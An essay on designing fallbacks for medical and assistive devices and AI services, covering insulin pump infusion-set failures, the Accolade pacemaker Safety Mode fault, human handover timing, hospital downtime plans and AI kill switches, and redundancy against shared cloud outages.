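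*Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* describes two common silent faults in insulin systems. One is a false reading caused by pressure on the sensor, for instance when the user sleeps on it. The other is a failure of the infusion set, the tube and small catheter that carry insulin under the skin. The pump records the insulin as delivered, but the user's glucose doesn't fall as it should. Pumps can monitor the pressure in the catheter, but many of these failures don't set off the pressure alarm. The usual precaution is to replace the set every three days, which wastes sets that still work and doesn't help if one fails on the first day.

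Software can look for signs that an infusion set has failed, such as glucose that stays high although the pump has delivered plenty of insulin. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* tested one such algorithm on data from ten infusion sets in a closed-loop study at a diabetes camp. The algorithm detected both failures and gave 0.32 false alarms per day, but two failures are too few to tell us much about how reliably it detects them.

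In a later, larger test, described in *Real-time Detection of Infusion Site Failures in a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Howsmon, Baysal and colleagues, 2018), nineteen people spent two weeks on a closed-loop system and two weeks on an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor, in random order. They wore each infusion set for up to seven days, so that more sets would fail than in normal use. The algorithm ran live during the closed-loop weeks. When it detected a failure, a clinician contacted the participant to confirm it and, if it was real, told them to replace the set. The team analysed the data from the other two weeks afterwards.

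| Arm | Failures | Share detected | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, live | 25 | 88.0% | 0.22 |
| Ordinary pump with sensor, analysed afterwards | 15 | 73.3% | 0.27 |

The live algorithm therefore caught 22 failures and missed three. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%, and the apparent advantage over the other arm may be due to chance. If all nineteen people completed the two weeks, 0.22 false alarms per day adds up to about 59, so roughly seven in ten alarms were false. That proportion would probably be higher among people who change their sets every three days, because they would have fewer real failures. The trade-off is still reasonable, because a false alarm takes a few minutes and perhaps a new infusion set, whereas a missed failure can leave someone without insulin overnight.

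However, even if the system detects a failed infusion set, stepping down won't help, because the preset insulin would go through the same faulty set until somebody replaces it. ADCES advises users to check for ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, and to change the set if glucose stays unexpectedly high, for example above 300 mg/dL for more than two hours.

Some pumps also have crude checks that can detect a problem without identifying its cause. The 780G can switch to a simpler mode when its insulin delivery reaches a limit, and the Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm if it has paused insulin, or delivered the maximum, for a long time. In both cases, the algorithm has adjusted insulin as far as it can without producing the expected change in glucose. A false sensor reading, a failed infusion set or an unannounced meal could each cause this. The Omnipod alarm therefore prompts the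 user to do a fingerstick check, which doesn't depend on the sensor.

### The Accolade pacemakers

The simpler mode may be dangerous even when a device detects a fault and switches as planned. This happened with Boston Scientific's Accolade family of pacemakers, which contain no machine learning. The family includes ordinary pacemakers and resynchronisation pacemakers, which coordinate the lower chambers of a weak heart.

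Boston Scientific (2024) explained that variations in assembly had left some pacemaker batteries with an unexpected concentration of lithium salts, which raised their internal resistance late in life. When an affected pacemaker used its radio, which takes a lot of power, the voltage dipped and the device reset itself. After three resets within 48 hours, it entered Safety Mode, a backup with fixed settings that doctors cannot change. About 70% of these events occurred in clinics, where staff triggered the fallback by reading the device with a programmer during a routine check.

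Safety Mode paces the heart at 72.5 beats per minute. Like pacemakers in general, it withholds a pulse whenever it senses a natural heartbeat, but it senses at high sensitivity between the tip of the wire in the heart and the metal case in the chest. It can therefore mistake signals from the chest muscles for heartbeats and withhold pulses that the patient needs. A patient whose own heart rhythm is adequate may not notice, but one who depends on the pacemaker may faint or die. Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues note in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* that the company had linked three deaths to the same mode in an earlier pacemaker family, the Ingenio. According to an abstract of the same study, the company had said that pacing might pause for about 20 seconds.

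A pacemaker that enters Safety Mode cannot leave it, so the patient needs surgery to replace the device. The surgery adds a risk, because the metal case is part of the pacing circuit and pacing fails when the surgeon lifts the case out of the chest. The patient may also not know that the pacemaker has changed modes. The FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) warned that only an office visit or remote monitoring can identify Safety Mode.

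Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) counted 1,360 Safety Mode events among about 1.37 million active devices. That is one in a thousand, but the figure is misleadingly low, because the fault appears only in the last four years or so of battery life and many of the devices were still new. The rates by age are more informative:

| Type of pacemaker | Group in the first warning, built before September 2018 | All others |
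|---|---|---|
| Resynchronisation, by 117 months | 3.27% | 1.16% |
| Two-chamber with standard battery, by 102 months | 0.75% | 0.14% |

The danger depends heavily on the patient. The notice cites a study by Caughron and colleagues of patients whom the fixed settings put at risk. When their pacemakers entered Safety Mode, 52% of these patients had major complications, including fainting, falls with injury, pauses in the heartbeat and death. The notice reported two deaths in all. By March 18, 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. Many of the injuries may be early replacement operations, since the company describes these as the most common outcome.

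The simple controller could not keep some patients safe. In the terms of the Simplex rule, those patients had no recoverable states, so no switching rule could have helped them. Switching to Safety Mode was also a poor response to the fault, because it gave up good pacing over a problem with a less important function. The radio overloaded the battery, but the pacemaker could still pace normally between resets.

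A backup with fixed settings still works if a fault has corrupted the patient's stored settings, and the mode kept pacing many patients whose pacemakers might otherwise have kept resetting. Boston Scientific says it intended the mode as emergency support, not as a substitute for long-term pacing. This is a fair defence of having a backup but a weak defence of these settings, because a dependent patient may need the mode for days or weeks until surgery.

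The company's repair follows the principle of graceful degradation more closely. Software released in August 2025 tests the battery every day and sends an alert if the battery's resistance is rising. If the battery gets worse, the software turns off the long-range radio before the resets begin, so the patient loses remote monitoring but keeps normal pacing. Staff can still communicate with the device by holding a wand over the patient's chest.

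The first version left some automatic radio activity running, which could still trigger Safety Mode, and a magnet near the chest could make a good battery fail the test. An update in March 2026 fixed both problems. The FDA says that wand checks in the clinic can still trigger Safety Mode in some dependent patients, and that the battery alert may be too sensitive, which can lead doctors to replace pacemakers too early. Replacing a pacemaker requires an operation, whereas a false alarm from an insulin pump may lead the user to replace an infusion set.

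Doctors also face a difficult choice about whether to replace an affected pacemaker before it fails. The Heart Rhythm Alliance advises them to consider replacing it in its last four years if the patient depends on it, while weighing the risk of infection and damage to the wires. In its 2026 notice, the FDA recommends against replacement until tests confirm the battery fault. The new software makes this advice easier to defend, since most patients should now get a warning, but the advice depends on the battery test working. The Heart Rhythm Society reported that in an earlier group of pacemakers with the same mode, the rate rose from 12% at ten years to 49% at eleven, so a year's delay can make a large difference.

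### When a random choice is good enough

Safety Mode was dangerous because one fixed action did not suit everyone. Oralytics, a trial of an app for people at risk of dental disease, could use a much cruder fallback because every available action was harmless. The app received data from an electric toothbrush, and twice a day a learning algorithm decided whether to send the user a message encouraging them to brush. If the algorithm could not get the data it needed, the system chose among the options at random, with equal probability (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*).

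The random choice was the last of several fallbacks. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the app stored a schedule of upcoming decisions and followed it if it lost contact with the server. If the server could not build a new schedule properly, it gave each message a 50% chance of being sent. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes a separate fallback to protect the learning process, in which the system stored malformed data but did not learn from it. All three fallbacks were used during the trial, after problems such as missing data and algorithm crashes.

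The learning process needs protection because this kind of algorithm influences the data it later learns from. It sends a message, the user responds or doesn't, and the response shapes the next decision. An unnoticed error can therefore grow over time, whereas a pump running a fixed formula would repeat the same error. MiWaves, a related trial for young adults trying to use less cannabis, had a different weakness. Ghosh and colleagues report that its algorithm ran on the same machine as the server software that delivered the messages, and a memory problem eventually crashed both. When the algorithm only failed to update, MiWaves kept using the last version that worked.

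A random choice was acceptable in Oralytics mainly because the stakes were low. An unnecessary message is a slight nuisance, and a missed one might mean the user brushes less well that evening. Dental disease takes months or years to develop, so a few days without personalization would make little difference. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) sets the goal that participants get some intervention even in the worst case, and a coin toss achieves this without any data about the user.

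Randomness also helped the researchers because they knew the probability of each message and could still use the results to study whether the messages worked. If staff had improvised during each failure, nobody could have worked out afterwards why they chose each message. Participants lost a little personalisation partly for the sake of better data, and such a small loss is easy to justify.

Choosing between actions at random could be lethal in an insulin pump, where one dose may be right and another ten times too large. Mental-health apps are a harder case, because a message that helps most users might distress someone in a crisis. An app that decided at random whether to send that message would send it half the time.

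## The case for handing control to a person

A person who takes over from a failed system can improvise and find out things that no sensor was measuring. For example, a counsellor who took over from a mental-health app could ask the user how the day had gone instead of picking a message at random.

Some emergencies in home ventilation need a person to fix them. Lipprandt, Liedtke and colleagues (2022), in *Causes of adverse events in home mechanical ventilation*, interviewed two nursing experts and surveyed eleven nurses in Germany. The causes they list include power cuts, device faults, vomiting, bent breathing tubes, blocked airways and tubes that come out of the windpipe. A second ventilator would not help with any of the last four, because the problem is between the machine and the lungs. Somebody has to clear the airway or restore the connection. If the ventilator fails, the same person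 can squeeze air into the patient's lungs with a resuscitation bag.

The person who would take control is often already at the bedside when something goes wrong. The nurses said critical incidents were most frequent while they were moving a patient, changing the tube or suctioning the airway. Eleven nurses are too few to establish how often incidents happen, but *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* reports a similar pattern in a neonatal intensive care unit. Ventilator alarms made up 29% of critical alarms when the nurse was in the room and about 12% when the nurse was elsewhere, partly because nursing care sets them off.

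A person can also answer for a decision. In Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), a repost of a trade-press article, Richard Zane of UCHealth says that AI at the Colorado hospital group may recommend treatment and prepare orders, but a clinician has to accept them. That clinician can give reasons to the family or to an inquiry. But holding people responsible is fair only if they had enough time and information to do better. Lipprandt and colleagues warn that a carer can become the "second victim" of an emergency.

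### Five steps and a time budget

The system has to detect the fault and alert someone, who then has to reach the patient, understand the problem and act. The times have to satisfy:

detect + alert + reach + understand + act + safety margin ≤ time to harm

The last four steps make up the handover.

Suppose a man cannot breathe without his ventilator, and his wife, who cares for him, sleeps in the next room. *Adaptation to Long-Term Home Non-Invasive Ventilation* describes relatives with similar arrangements, who sleep away from the noisy machine but close enough to help, and wake when the alarm sounds. One night the ventilator stops. Lipprandt and colleagues say that such a failure can cause brain damage or death "within minutes", but they give no response times, so all the figures below are assumptions, including the 240 seconds before the man is harmed.

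| Step | What has to happen | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The ventilator senses that the airflow has stopped | 15 s |
| Alert | The alarm wakes his wife | 45 s |
| Reach | She gets to his bed | 20 s |
| Understand | She sees that the machine is dead and decides to use the bag | 30 s |
| Act | She connects the bag and gives the first effective breaths | 40 s |
| Total | | 150 s |

This leaves a margin of 90 seconds, which is easily lost. If the bag is in a cupboard downstairs and takes a minute to fetch, only 30 seconds remain. If she sleeps through another two minutes of the alarm, the total rises to 270 seconds and her help comes too late. Lipprandt and colleagues list a sleeping carer among the causes of harm.

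The other four steps take 105 seconds, so she has to wake within 75 seconds every time to keep a one-minute margin. If she does so on 98% of occasions and ventilation fails ten times a year, the chance of at least one late response in a year is about 18%. The ten failures include blocked and disconnected tubes, since ten faults in the ventilator alone would be unusually many.

The cheapest improvements are an extra alarm by his wife's pillow and a bag hanging beside his bed. Lipprandt and colleagues also recommend a backup battery and a list of emergency numbers. The battery is more valuable than the list because it can prevent the emergency, whereas an ambulance may take a long time to reach a rural home. Paramedics can take over from his wife once they arrive, but she has to handle the first four minutes.

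A handover could safely take much longer for someone who uses a ventilator only at night and can breathe unaided for hours than for someone who needs the same machine almost continuously. *Experiences and support needs of patients receiving home mechanical ventilation* describes dependence ranging from night-time use to nearly continuous use.

### What the person needs to know

The assumed 30 seconds for understanding is realistic only if the alarm makes the problem obvious, and someone who has just woken up shouldn't have to look up a code. On a home ventilator, a high-pressure alarm can mean a blocked airway and a low-pressure alarm can mean that the tube has come out. Lipprandt and colleagues want carers to learn the difference and manufacturers to make alarms easier to understand.

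Taking over a drug infusion requires more information. The FDA recommends that a closed-loop device show why the mode changed, the dose so far, the patient's recent vital signs, and how to resolve the problem. In the invented case below, a nurse takes over when a pump that controls a patient's blood pressure loses its sensor.

| What the nurse needs to know | Example | Likely mistake without it |
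|---|---|---|
| Why the mode changed | The pressure sensor came loose at 02:14 | She treats a missing reading as a collapse in blood pressure |
| What the pump delivered | The dose doubled in 40 minutes and is now fixed | She doesn't realise that the patient needed more and more support |
| Recent vital signs | Pressure was steady, but heart rate rose from 85 to 120 | She takes the steady pressure as a sign of health |
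| What to do next | Measure pressure with a cuff, then reconnect the sensor | She leaves the pump on a dose that no longer suits the patient |

The doubled dose and the racing heart suggest the patient may be bleeding. A message that said only "sensor disconnected" would lead the clinician to fix the cable first.

The FDA also recommends that a device warn the user when it is approaching its safe limits, for instance when it has delivered the maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching its target. The warning lets the nurse start assessing the patient while the automation is still working, so she has less to work out if it fails.

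The FDA says nothing should prevent the user from safely taking over once a device is in a fallback mode. Designers should allow for the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training. These needs can conflict with other safety features. For example, a locked menu that stops a child from changing a dose may also stop a grandparent who has never learned the code. The FDA wants makers to verify that users can perform the expected tasks and to study how users respond to faults in realistic use. It also warns that people who rarely intervene may lose track of the patient's condition, in addition to any loss of skill.

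The condition of the person taking over matters as well. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the US aviation regulator. The requirements include detecting that an operator is tired and letting a human authorise a restart after a failure. Both would be useful at home. A relative already woken twice that night by alarms will probably respond more slowly, and a robot arm that restarts while she is freeing the patient could injure them both. But many of these requirements come from fields where trained operators are on duty, so they are only a starting point for families.

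### Paper forms and off switches in hospitals

Hospitals hand work over to people on a large scale whenever their electronic health records go down. ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, treats occasional outages as inevitable. They can lead to medication errors, missing scans and delayed follow-up of test results. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025) is a checklist on which hospitals rate their own preparations. It includes:

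- paper forms for the record system's key functions
- staff training and testing in downtime procedures
- a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the same computers
- a generator with enough fuel for a long power cut
- written procedures, including how to identify patients correctly before, during and after an outage

The separate means of communication protects against a common-cause failure. If a hospital announces outages by email and the email system runs on the failed network, the wards won't get the message. ONC also wants hospitals to deal with systems that are running but unacceptably slow, and to plan how they will resume exchanging data after an outage. Without such a plan, a doctor might consult the restored record before anyone has entered a dose that a nurse wrote on paper. Because hospitals score themselves, a good rating is only weak evidence that they are prepared.

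A nurse working from a blank form also can't see what the patient received yesterday. Parkview Health, an Indiana hospital group, therefore keeps a nearly up-to-date copy of its records with an independent host, according to *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* (Becker's Hospital Review). Clinicians can open the copy on a smartphone over the mobile network when most other systems are down.

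A paper fallback works best when staff can do the whole task by hand. *From Episodic Checks to Continuous Clinical Monitoring* proposes an AI system that photographs care-home residents' meal trays to detect poor eating, and offers a paper or tablet checklist as the simpler option. Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, advises fertility clinics to document a manual fallback for their AI tools, host them on-site, and agree clear service terms with suppliers. If a hospital's software checks hundreds of patients every minute, no ward has enough nurses to do the same by hand, so the hospital has to decide in advance which patients the nurses will check first.

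Staff also need to know when to switch to paper. *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency* describes a laminated card that a nurse manager keeps beside an AI triage tablet. Green means power is stable and staff can use the full model, amber means power is intermittent and they should use a lighter model on the device, and red means a blackout and they should use the paper protocol. Nobody has to diagnose a fault to follow the card. It covers only power problems, so it would still allow staff to use a model that gives bad advice while power is stable.

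Hospitals need a way to turn off a tool that gives bad advice. UCHealth keeps what it calls "an immediate kill switch" on its AI agents, according to Awesome Capital. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, September 2026) reports that hospital technology leaders, including Parkview's Hasan Ahmad, now design the shutoff before they launch a tool.

In SeamlessMD's *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*, the notes to a podcast, Ahmad says he wants a single slide before launch that names the tool's owner and defines both success and failure as numbers. Removing a tool later is much harder, because by then the hospital has signed a contract and spent money, and a colleague is championing the tool. He also wants the contract to require the supplier to provide monitoring data, and he wants a named person to review the data. This is good advice, because someone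 must know when to switch the tool off and have the authority to do it.

Detection is often the slowest step. The interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that most institutions monitor their clinical AI with ad hoc methods. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything, so the hospital began by checking at least once a year. With annual checks, a bad tool could run for almost twelve months before anyone noticed, and being able to switch it off in a second would barely shorten that time. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, argue that hospitals should define who is accountable for a tool's risks throughout its life. ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025), which include the outage checklist, now also cover AI under hospitals' organisational responsibilities.

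Even after a system detects a fault, staff may ignore the alert. Ahmad mentions one alert that fired 94,000 times in six months and led to action 1% of the time. People who have learned to dismiss alerts will probably dismiss an important one too. Parkview has cut its interruptive alerts by roughly a quarter, and Ahmad says the hospital saw no harm as a result.

Turning a tool off is only part of the handover. If a hospital disables its triage software without assigning anyone to sort the patients, the software stops making mistakes but the queue grows. The shutdown plan should therefore name the people who will take over the work.

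### Helpers at a distance

People who use assistive technology often have no staff nearby, so the person who takes over may be somewhere else. Be My Eyes connects blind people to sighted volunteers by live video, and Aira connects them to trained agents. If an AI model can't read a medicine label, the user can show it to a human instead. Remote help also avoids travel, which is often the slowest step.

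This backup works well when the AI model or its server fails, provided that the video service doesn't share the server. It is useless if the phone's battery is dead, the camera is broken or there is no signal. The user also has to know that something is wrong, and a blind user has no reason to call if the AI's answer is fluent but mistaken. It would be sensible to ask a human to read a medicine label whenever a mistake could be dangerous. A remote helper is a poor guide at a road crossing, because the video is delayed and shows only part of the traffic, but the user can usually wait on the pavement until they find a better one.

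A carer on call can do physical tasks that a remote helper can't. Someone who lives twenty minutes away can finish feeding a person whose robot has stopped, or change a failed infusion set, but would arrive too late to help a person who has stopped breathing.

A remote operator might be able to move a stuck robot without travelling. If a feeding robot's planning software fails with the spoon near the user's mouth, an operator could look through its cameras and back the arm away. This requires working motors, a network connection and an available operator. A company might plan its staffing around occasional, unrelated faults, but a bad software update could stop every robot at once. If 200 robots stopped together and four operators each took five minutes per robot, the last user would wait over four hours. A feeding robot should therefore also have a way to release the user without an operator.

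### Specifying who takes over

In *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt try to turn these requirements into rules for autonomous robots. They start with the case of a robot that loses its permission to act while moving a patient from bed to wheelchair. Stopping then could cause the harm the rule was supposed to prevent, so they separate the decision to withdraw permission from the decision to stop.

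When a serious problem arises, the robot first switches to a restricted mode and slows down. It then completes the current action as far as a safe intermediate state, such as returning the patient to a supported position. Only then does it request a human operator, reporting its current state, what triggered the request and what the handover requires. The robot's operating authorisation has to specify three things in advance:

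- the qualifications that the receiving operator needs
- the maximum time allowed for a response
- what happens if no qualified operator is available in that time

If nobody takes over in time, the robot makes a controlled stop. By then the patient should be in a supported position, so stopping is much safer than it would have been mid-transfer.

The order of these steps is the best part of the proposal, because the robot does the urgent work before it asks for help. But a motor failure could leave it unable to finish the movement. Eide and Holt also allow an immediate power cut at any point in a task after certain violations, such as exceeding a force limit. Cutting power in the middle of a transfer could drop the patient. They would do better to make an exception whenever the robot is carrying someone's weight.

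They have not tested the protocol and give no time limits for its steps, which they say depend on the task. They invite practitioners to supply timings. Until somebody does, the rule that a handover needs a maximum delay is sound but incomplete. The maximum must be based on how soon the patient would come to harm. Otherwise, a company could choose whatever response time its staffing allows.

Returning control to the robot also takes people. To regain its authorisation under the proposal, a robot first plans actions that a human must confirm before it carries them out, then goes through a supervised trial and an audit. This is a reasonable precaution, but someone has to help the patient in the meantime.

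### When nobody can respond

The main objection to handover is that many users cannot act on an alarm themselves and live alone or with people who can't help, so an alarm may do little to protect them.

The best answer is to make handover the second response to a fault, after an automatic fallback. The insulin pump in the opening example switched to a steady rate before its user woke, so a handover that took four and a half hours did her no harm. The device can also sound its alarm earlier. If a battery will run out at three in the morning, the alarm should sound at bedtime, when the user is awake and a neighbour may still answer the phone.

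A device can also call several people, but calling them one at a time can take too long. Suppose a man lives alone and his device's simpler mode is safe for 60 minutes. The device gives him, then his daughter, then a neighbour ten minutes each to respond before it calls a monitoring centre, whose responder needs 30 minutes to arrive and five to act. Help comes after 65 minutes, which is too late. If the device instead calls the daughter, the neighbour and the centre as soon as the man's ten minutes are up, help comes after 45 minutes at the latest. However, calling everyone at once leads to more unnecessary visits, and a man who has been embarrassed by several false alarms may turn the system off.

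A device could also ask a relative before the night begins to confirm that they are on call, and use more cautious settings if nobody does. For example, an insulin pump could aim for a slightly higher glucose level on nights when its user is alone, which would make dangerous lows less likely but glucose control somewhat worse.

The alarm also has to suit the person's abilities. A deaf user may need a vibrating pad under the pillow. A paralysed user who is awake can often tell a helper what to do, but needs a way to summon one, such as a switch they can operate with their breath or eyes.

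None of this is enough for someone who lives alone and cannot breathe without a ventilator. Nobody can be sure of reaching them within four minutes, so the ventilator has to keep running after a fault.

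## The case for keeping the main function running

If a system has no safe state without a particular function, that function has to keep working when a fault occurs. The clearest case is a ventilator used by a man who lives alone and cannot breathe without it.

This argument is strong but narrow. It covers a ventilator's delivery of air, not its touchscreen or data link, so only some parts need a backup. The backup also has to last only until a safe state is available. A walking exoskeleton that loses its main controller may need half a minute of reserve control to lower its wearer into a nearby chair, while a ventilator has to keep going until someone brings a replacement, which could take all night.

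### Spare machines and spare power

A backup ventilator kept in a cupboard is a form of handover, because somebody has to connect it. For a man on his own, the backup has to start by itself and feed the same breathing tube through a valve, and both machines then depend on that valve. The backup makes being alone less dangerous for him, but he would still need another person if the tube became blocked or disconnected.

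Two units are enough if a broken one stops working, but not if it keeps giving wrong answers. When two glucose sensors read 60 and 140 mg/dL, the pump has no way to determine which is wrong, and an insulin dose that suits 140 could be dangerous at 60. A third sensor lets the pump use the reading that two sensors agree on. But if the user wears all three on the same side of the body and rolls onto them, they may all give the same false reading.

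A reserve battery is usually the best value, because it is cheap and shares few causes of failure with the mains, but the mechanism that switches the power over can also fail. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main supply to one of Google's three data-centre zones in London. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that the resulting problems lasted about six hours and affected hospitals, banks and courts. Google blamed an error in the power-control logic, which did not check both the voltage drop and the circuit breaker's physical position. The effect on patients is unclear. *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, says an outage-tracking site showed reports of trouble at NHS England, which had not yet commented.

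### The arithmetic of a second unit

Suppose that each of two units is unavailable for a fraction q of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for q² of the time. Now suppose that a fraction b of failures strikes both units at once. The fraction of time with nothing working is then roughly:

q² + b × q

The q² term covers coincidental failures, and the b × q term covers failures with a shared cause. With q = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006, which is slightly too high because q² also includes some of the shared failures.

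| Arrangement, with each unit down 1% of the time | Fraction of time with nothing working | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 | 88 |
| Two units, no shared causes | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| Two units, 5% of failures shared | 0.0006 | 5.3 |
| Two units, half of failures shared | 0.0051 | 45 |

In the third row, one failure in twenty has a shared cause, but shared causes account for five-sixths of the time with nothing working. If those causes hit all three units, adding a third identical unit would reduce the total only from 5.3 hours to about 4.4. Replacing one of the two units with a different design that cuts b to 1% would reduce the total to 1.8 hours.

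Shared causes outweigh coincidences whenever b is larger than q, and by a larger factor when the units are more reliable. If each unit is down only 0.1% of the time and b is still 5%, the shared term is fifty times the coincidence term.

The table also shows why cost is a serious objection. The first unit works for about 8,670 hours a year, while the second costs about the same but adds only about 82. If the machine is a feeding robot, a carer could feed the person by hand for most of those extra hours, but for someone who cannot breathe unaided, they would justify almost any price.

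Even so, 5.3 hours a year would be far too much for him, and the total doesn't show how long each interruption lasts, which matters most. It could be one long failure or 79 gaps of four minutes each, any of which might injure him. A blind person using a camera aid would find the short gaps annoying, but a single five-hour gap could leave them stranded. A ventilator's designers should therefore count the interruptions that last long enough to cause harm, rather than aim for a percentage of uptime.

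### Two assistants on one cloud

Two AI assistants that run on the same cloud share its infrastructure, so b may be much higher than 5%, even though many people would expect the assistants to be a good backup for each other. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and identified infrastructure as the main cause of those in language-model services.

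Two apps from different companies can also share a base model. On January 8, 2026, ChatGPT and the interface other companies use to access OpenAI's models failed for about an hour whenever a prompt contained an image, according to IsDown's *Increased error rate for ChatGPT and API for prompts with images* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notice. Two visual aids that sent their photos to those models could have failed at the same time. An automatic check that sent only text might not have detected the failure.

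Human helpers can depend on the same cloud. On October 20, 2025, blind users of Be My Eyes could not connect calls to its sighted volunteers from 06:55 to 11:49 UTC. According to Be My Eyes' *Incident*, the cause was an outage in US-East-1, a group of Amazon data centres in Virginia. Calls then began to get through, but Be My Eyes' *API down* (2025) did not report normal call routing until 18:53. Be My Eyes' *Connectivity Issues With Third-Party Provider* (2025) reports more call and chat failures on November 18, again because of an outside supplier.

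Be My Eyes (2026) traced a 37-minute disruption on June 1, 2026 to its own database rather than to an outside supplier, so a user with a second app could have switched to it. Three incidents are too few to estimate b, but two of them began at an outside supplier, so 5% looks optimistic.

Published uptime is also a doubtful guide to q. Be My Eyes reported 99.83% uptime for its API on its status page over the 90 days to October 22, 2025, which implies about 3.7 hours of downtime. But users could not connect calls for nearly five hours on October 20 alone, so the percentage evidently doesn't measure whether a blind person could reach a volunteer.

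Cloud outages have also kept relatives from seeing the glucose readings of someone with diabetes. Dexcom makes glucose sensors, and its Follow app shows family members the wearer's readings through a cloud server, according to Dexcom's *What do I do if I don't see my child's CGM values*. The app went down on June 12, 2025, during what Dexcom's *Cloudflare, GCP IAM outage* (2025) describes as a failure at Cloudflare and Google Cloud. Pingoru's *Dexcom incident* (2025) reports that the outage lasted 2 hours 17 minutes and affected the app on all three servers. Having several servers did not prevent the outage because the same failure affected them all. The sensor still sent readings directly to the wearer's own phone, so the bedside alarm kept working.

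A parent's petition, *Improve Dexcom Follow Safety*, describes a more worrying failure. Just before 2 a.m. one December 5, the parent noticed by chance that no data had arrived for more than 90 minutes. No alarm had sounded, and Dexcom's status page showed everything working. This is one family's account, but it illustrates how a backup can fail without warning, so that a parent who believes the app is working has no reason to get up and check.

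Some services cope better because their essential work doesn't depend on what failed. During Microsoft's outage in November 2026, the Toronto hospital network Unity Health lost some of its email but said patient care was unaffected, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). The UK's National Health Service said the outage disrupted its work, while staff tried to keep critical services and appointments going.

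None of these reports documents an injury, but that is only weak evidence that nobody was hurt. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, counts a worldwide outage that July as causing no harm. A company's outage log wouldn't normally record what happened to a blind man halfway through a journey.

### A second provider

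An app can reduce these shared causes by using models from two companies. A program called a gateway sends each request to one provider and redirects it to the other if the first fails. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a 2025 study of 156 severe incidents in model serving, supports this approach by recommending automatic failover as a quick way to recover.

Two providers may still share a supplier. Anthropic said that Microsoft's November outage affected some Claude services, and Haranas lists OpenAI among the affected organisations too. Failover can also spread an outage, because if all of one provider's customers move to another within a minute, the sudden load may bring down the second provider.

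The gateway is another part that every request depends on. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes what happened when a provider returned a brief error to 100 automated agents. All the agents retried after the same fixed delay, so they overloaded the provider each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Adding a random delay is a simple fix. If 100 agents spread their retries evenly over ten seconds, the provider receives about ten per second instead of 100 at once.

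Another fault was in the counter that limits how many requests can run at once. After certain errors, the gateway failed to subtract the finished request, so the counter eventually blocked new requests even when the provider had recovered. Pandey and Singh observe that such controls are most likely to fail when a provider is having problems, which is also when people need them most.

Pandey and Singh consider silent faults the most serious. In one such fault, two requests from the same conversation overlapped, and the second overwrote what the first had saved, but the gateway reported success each time. In a health assistant, the lost message could be the one in which the user mentioned a penicillin allergy. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, a company in the gateway business. They catalogue only five faults, three of them from one project's bug reports, so their work shows how gateways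 can fail but not how often.

### A smaller model on the device

A model that runs on the user's phone needs neither a provider nor a network, so it shares far fewer causes of failure with the main model. It could read out a medicine label during a cloud outage. It still needs the phone's camera and battery, so a broken phone would disable both models.

Clinics can also keep a local copy of the system. In fertility treatment, some decisions, such as when to trigger ovulation, cannot wait for an outage to end. Chang recommends an on-site installation that synchronises with the cloud. Synchronising keeps the copy up to date, but it could also install a bad update in both places. The clinic would be safer if the local copy stayed one version behind until the new version had proved reliable.

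Local models also need upkeep. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 failures reported by people running open-source language models and found that the main difficulties came from the surrounding software, settings and deployment rather than from flaws in the models. A hospital may have staff who can fix such problems, but a blind person at home may discover during an outage that last month's phone update broke the backup.

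The hardest objection is that the backup behaves differently from the model the user knows. Suppose a blind woman's usual assistant tells her when a photo is too blurred to read, and over several months she learns to rely on its answers when it gives no warning. The smaller backup model guesses at blurred photos in the same voice, so she may trust a wrong answer, which is more dangerous than getting an error message.

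If an app for blind users switches to a smaller backup model, it should announce the change, use a different voice and refuse tasks that the smaller model does badly. It might read printed text but decline to describe traffic. The user gets less help than usual but can plan around a clear refusal. A companion chatbot is harder to back up, because the user may depend on its manner and its memory of past conversations. A replacement with the same name but without these could be more upsetting than a notice that the service will return in an hour.

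### An ambulance that leaves anyway

All these backups need something to trigger the switch. A wrong answer is harder to detect than a lost connection. A technology developer interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) warned that neural networks can be highly confident and wrong. A device that switches only when its model's confidence is low would therefore miss some of the worst errors.

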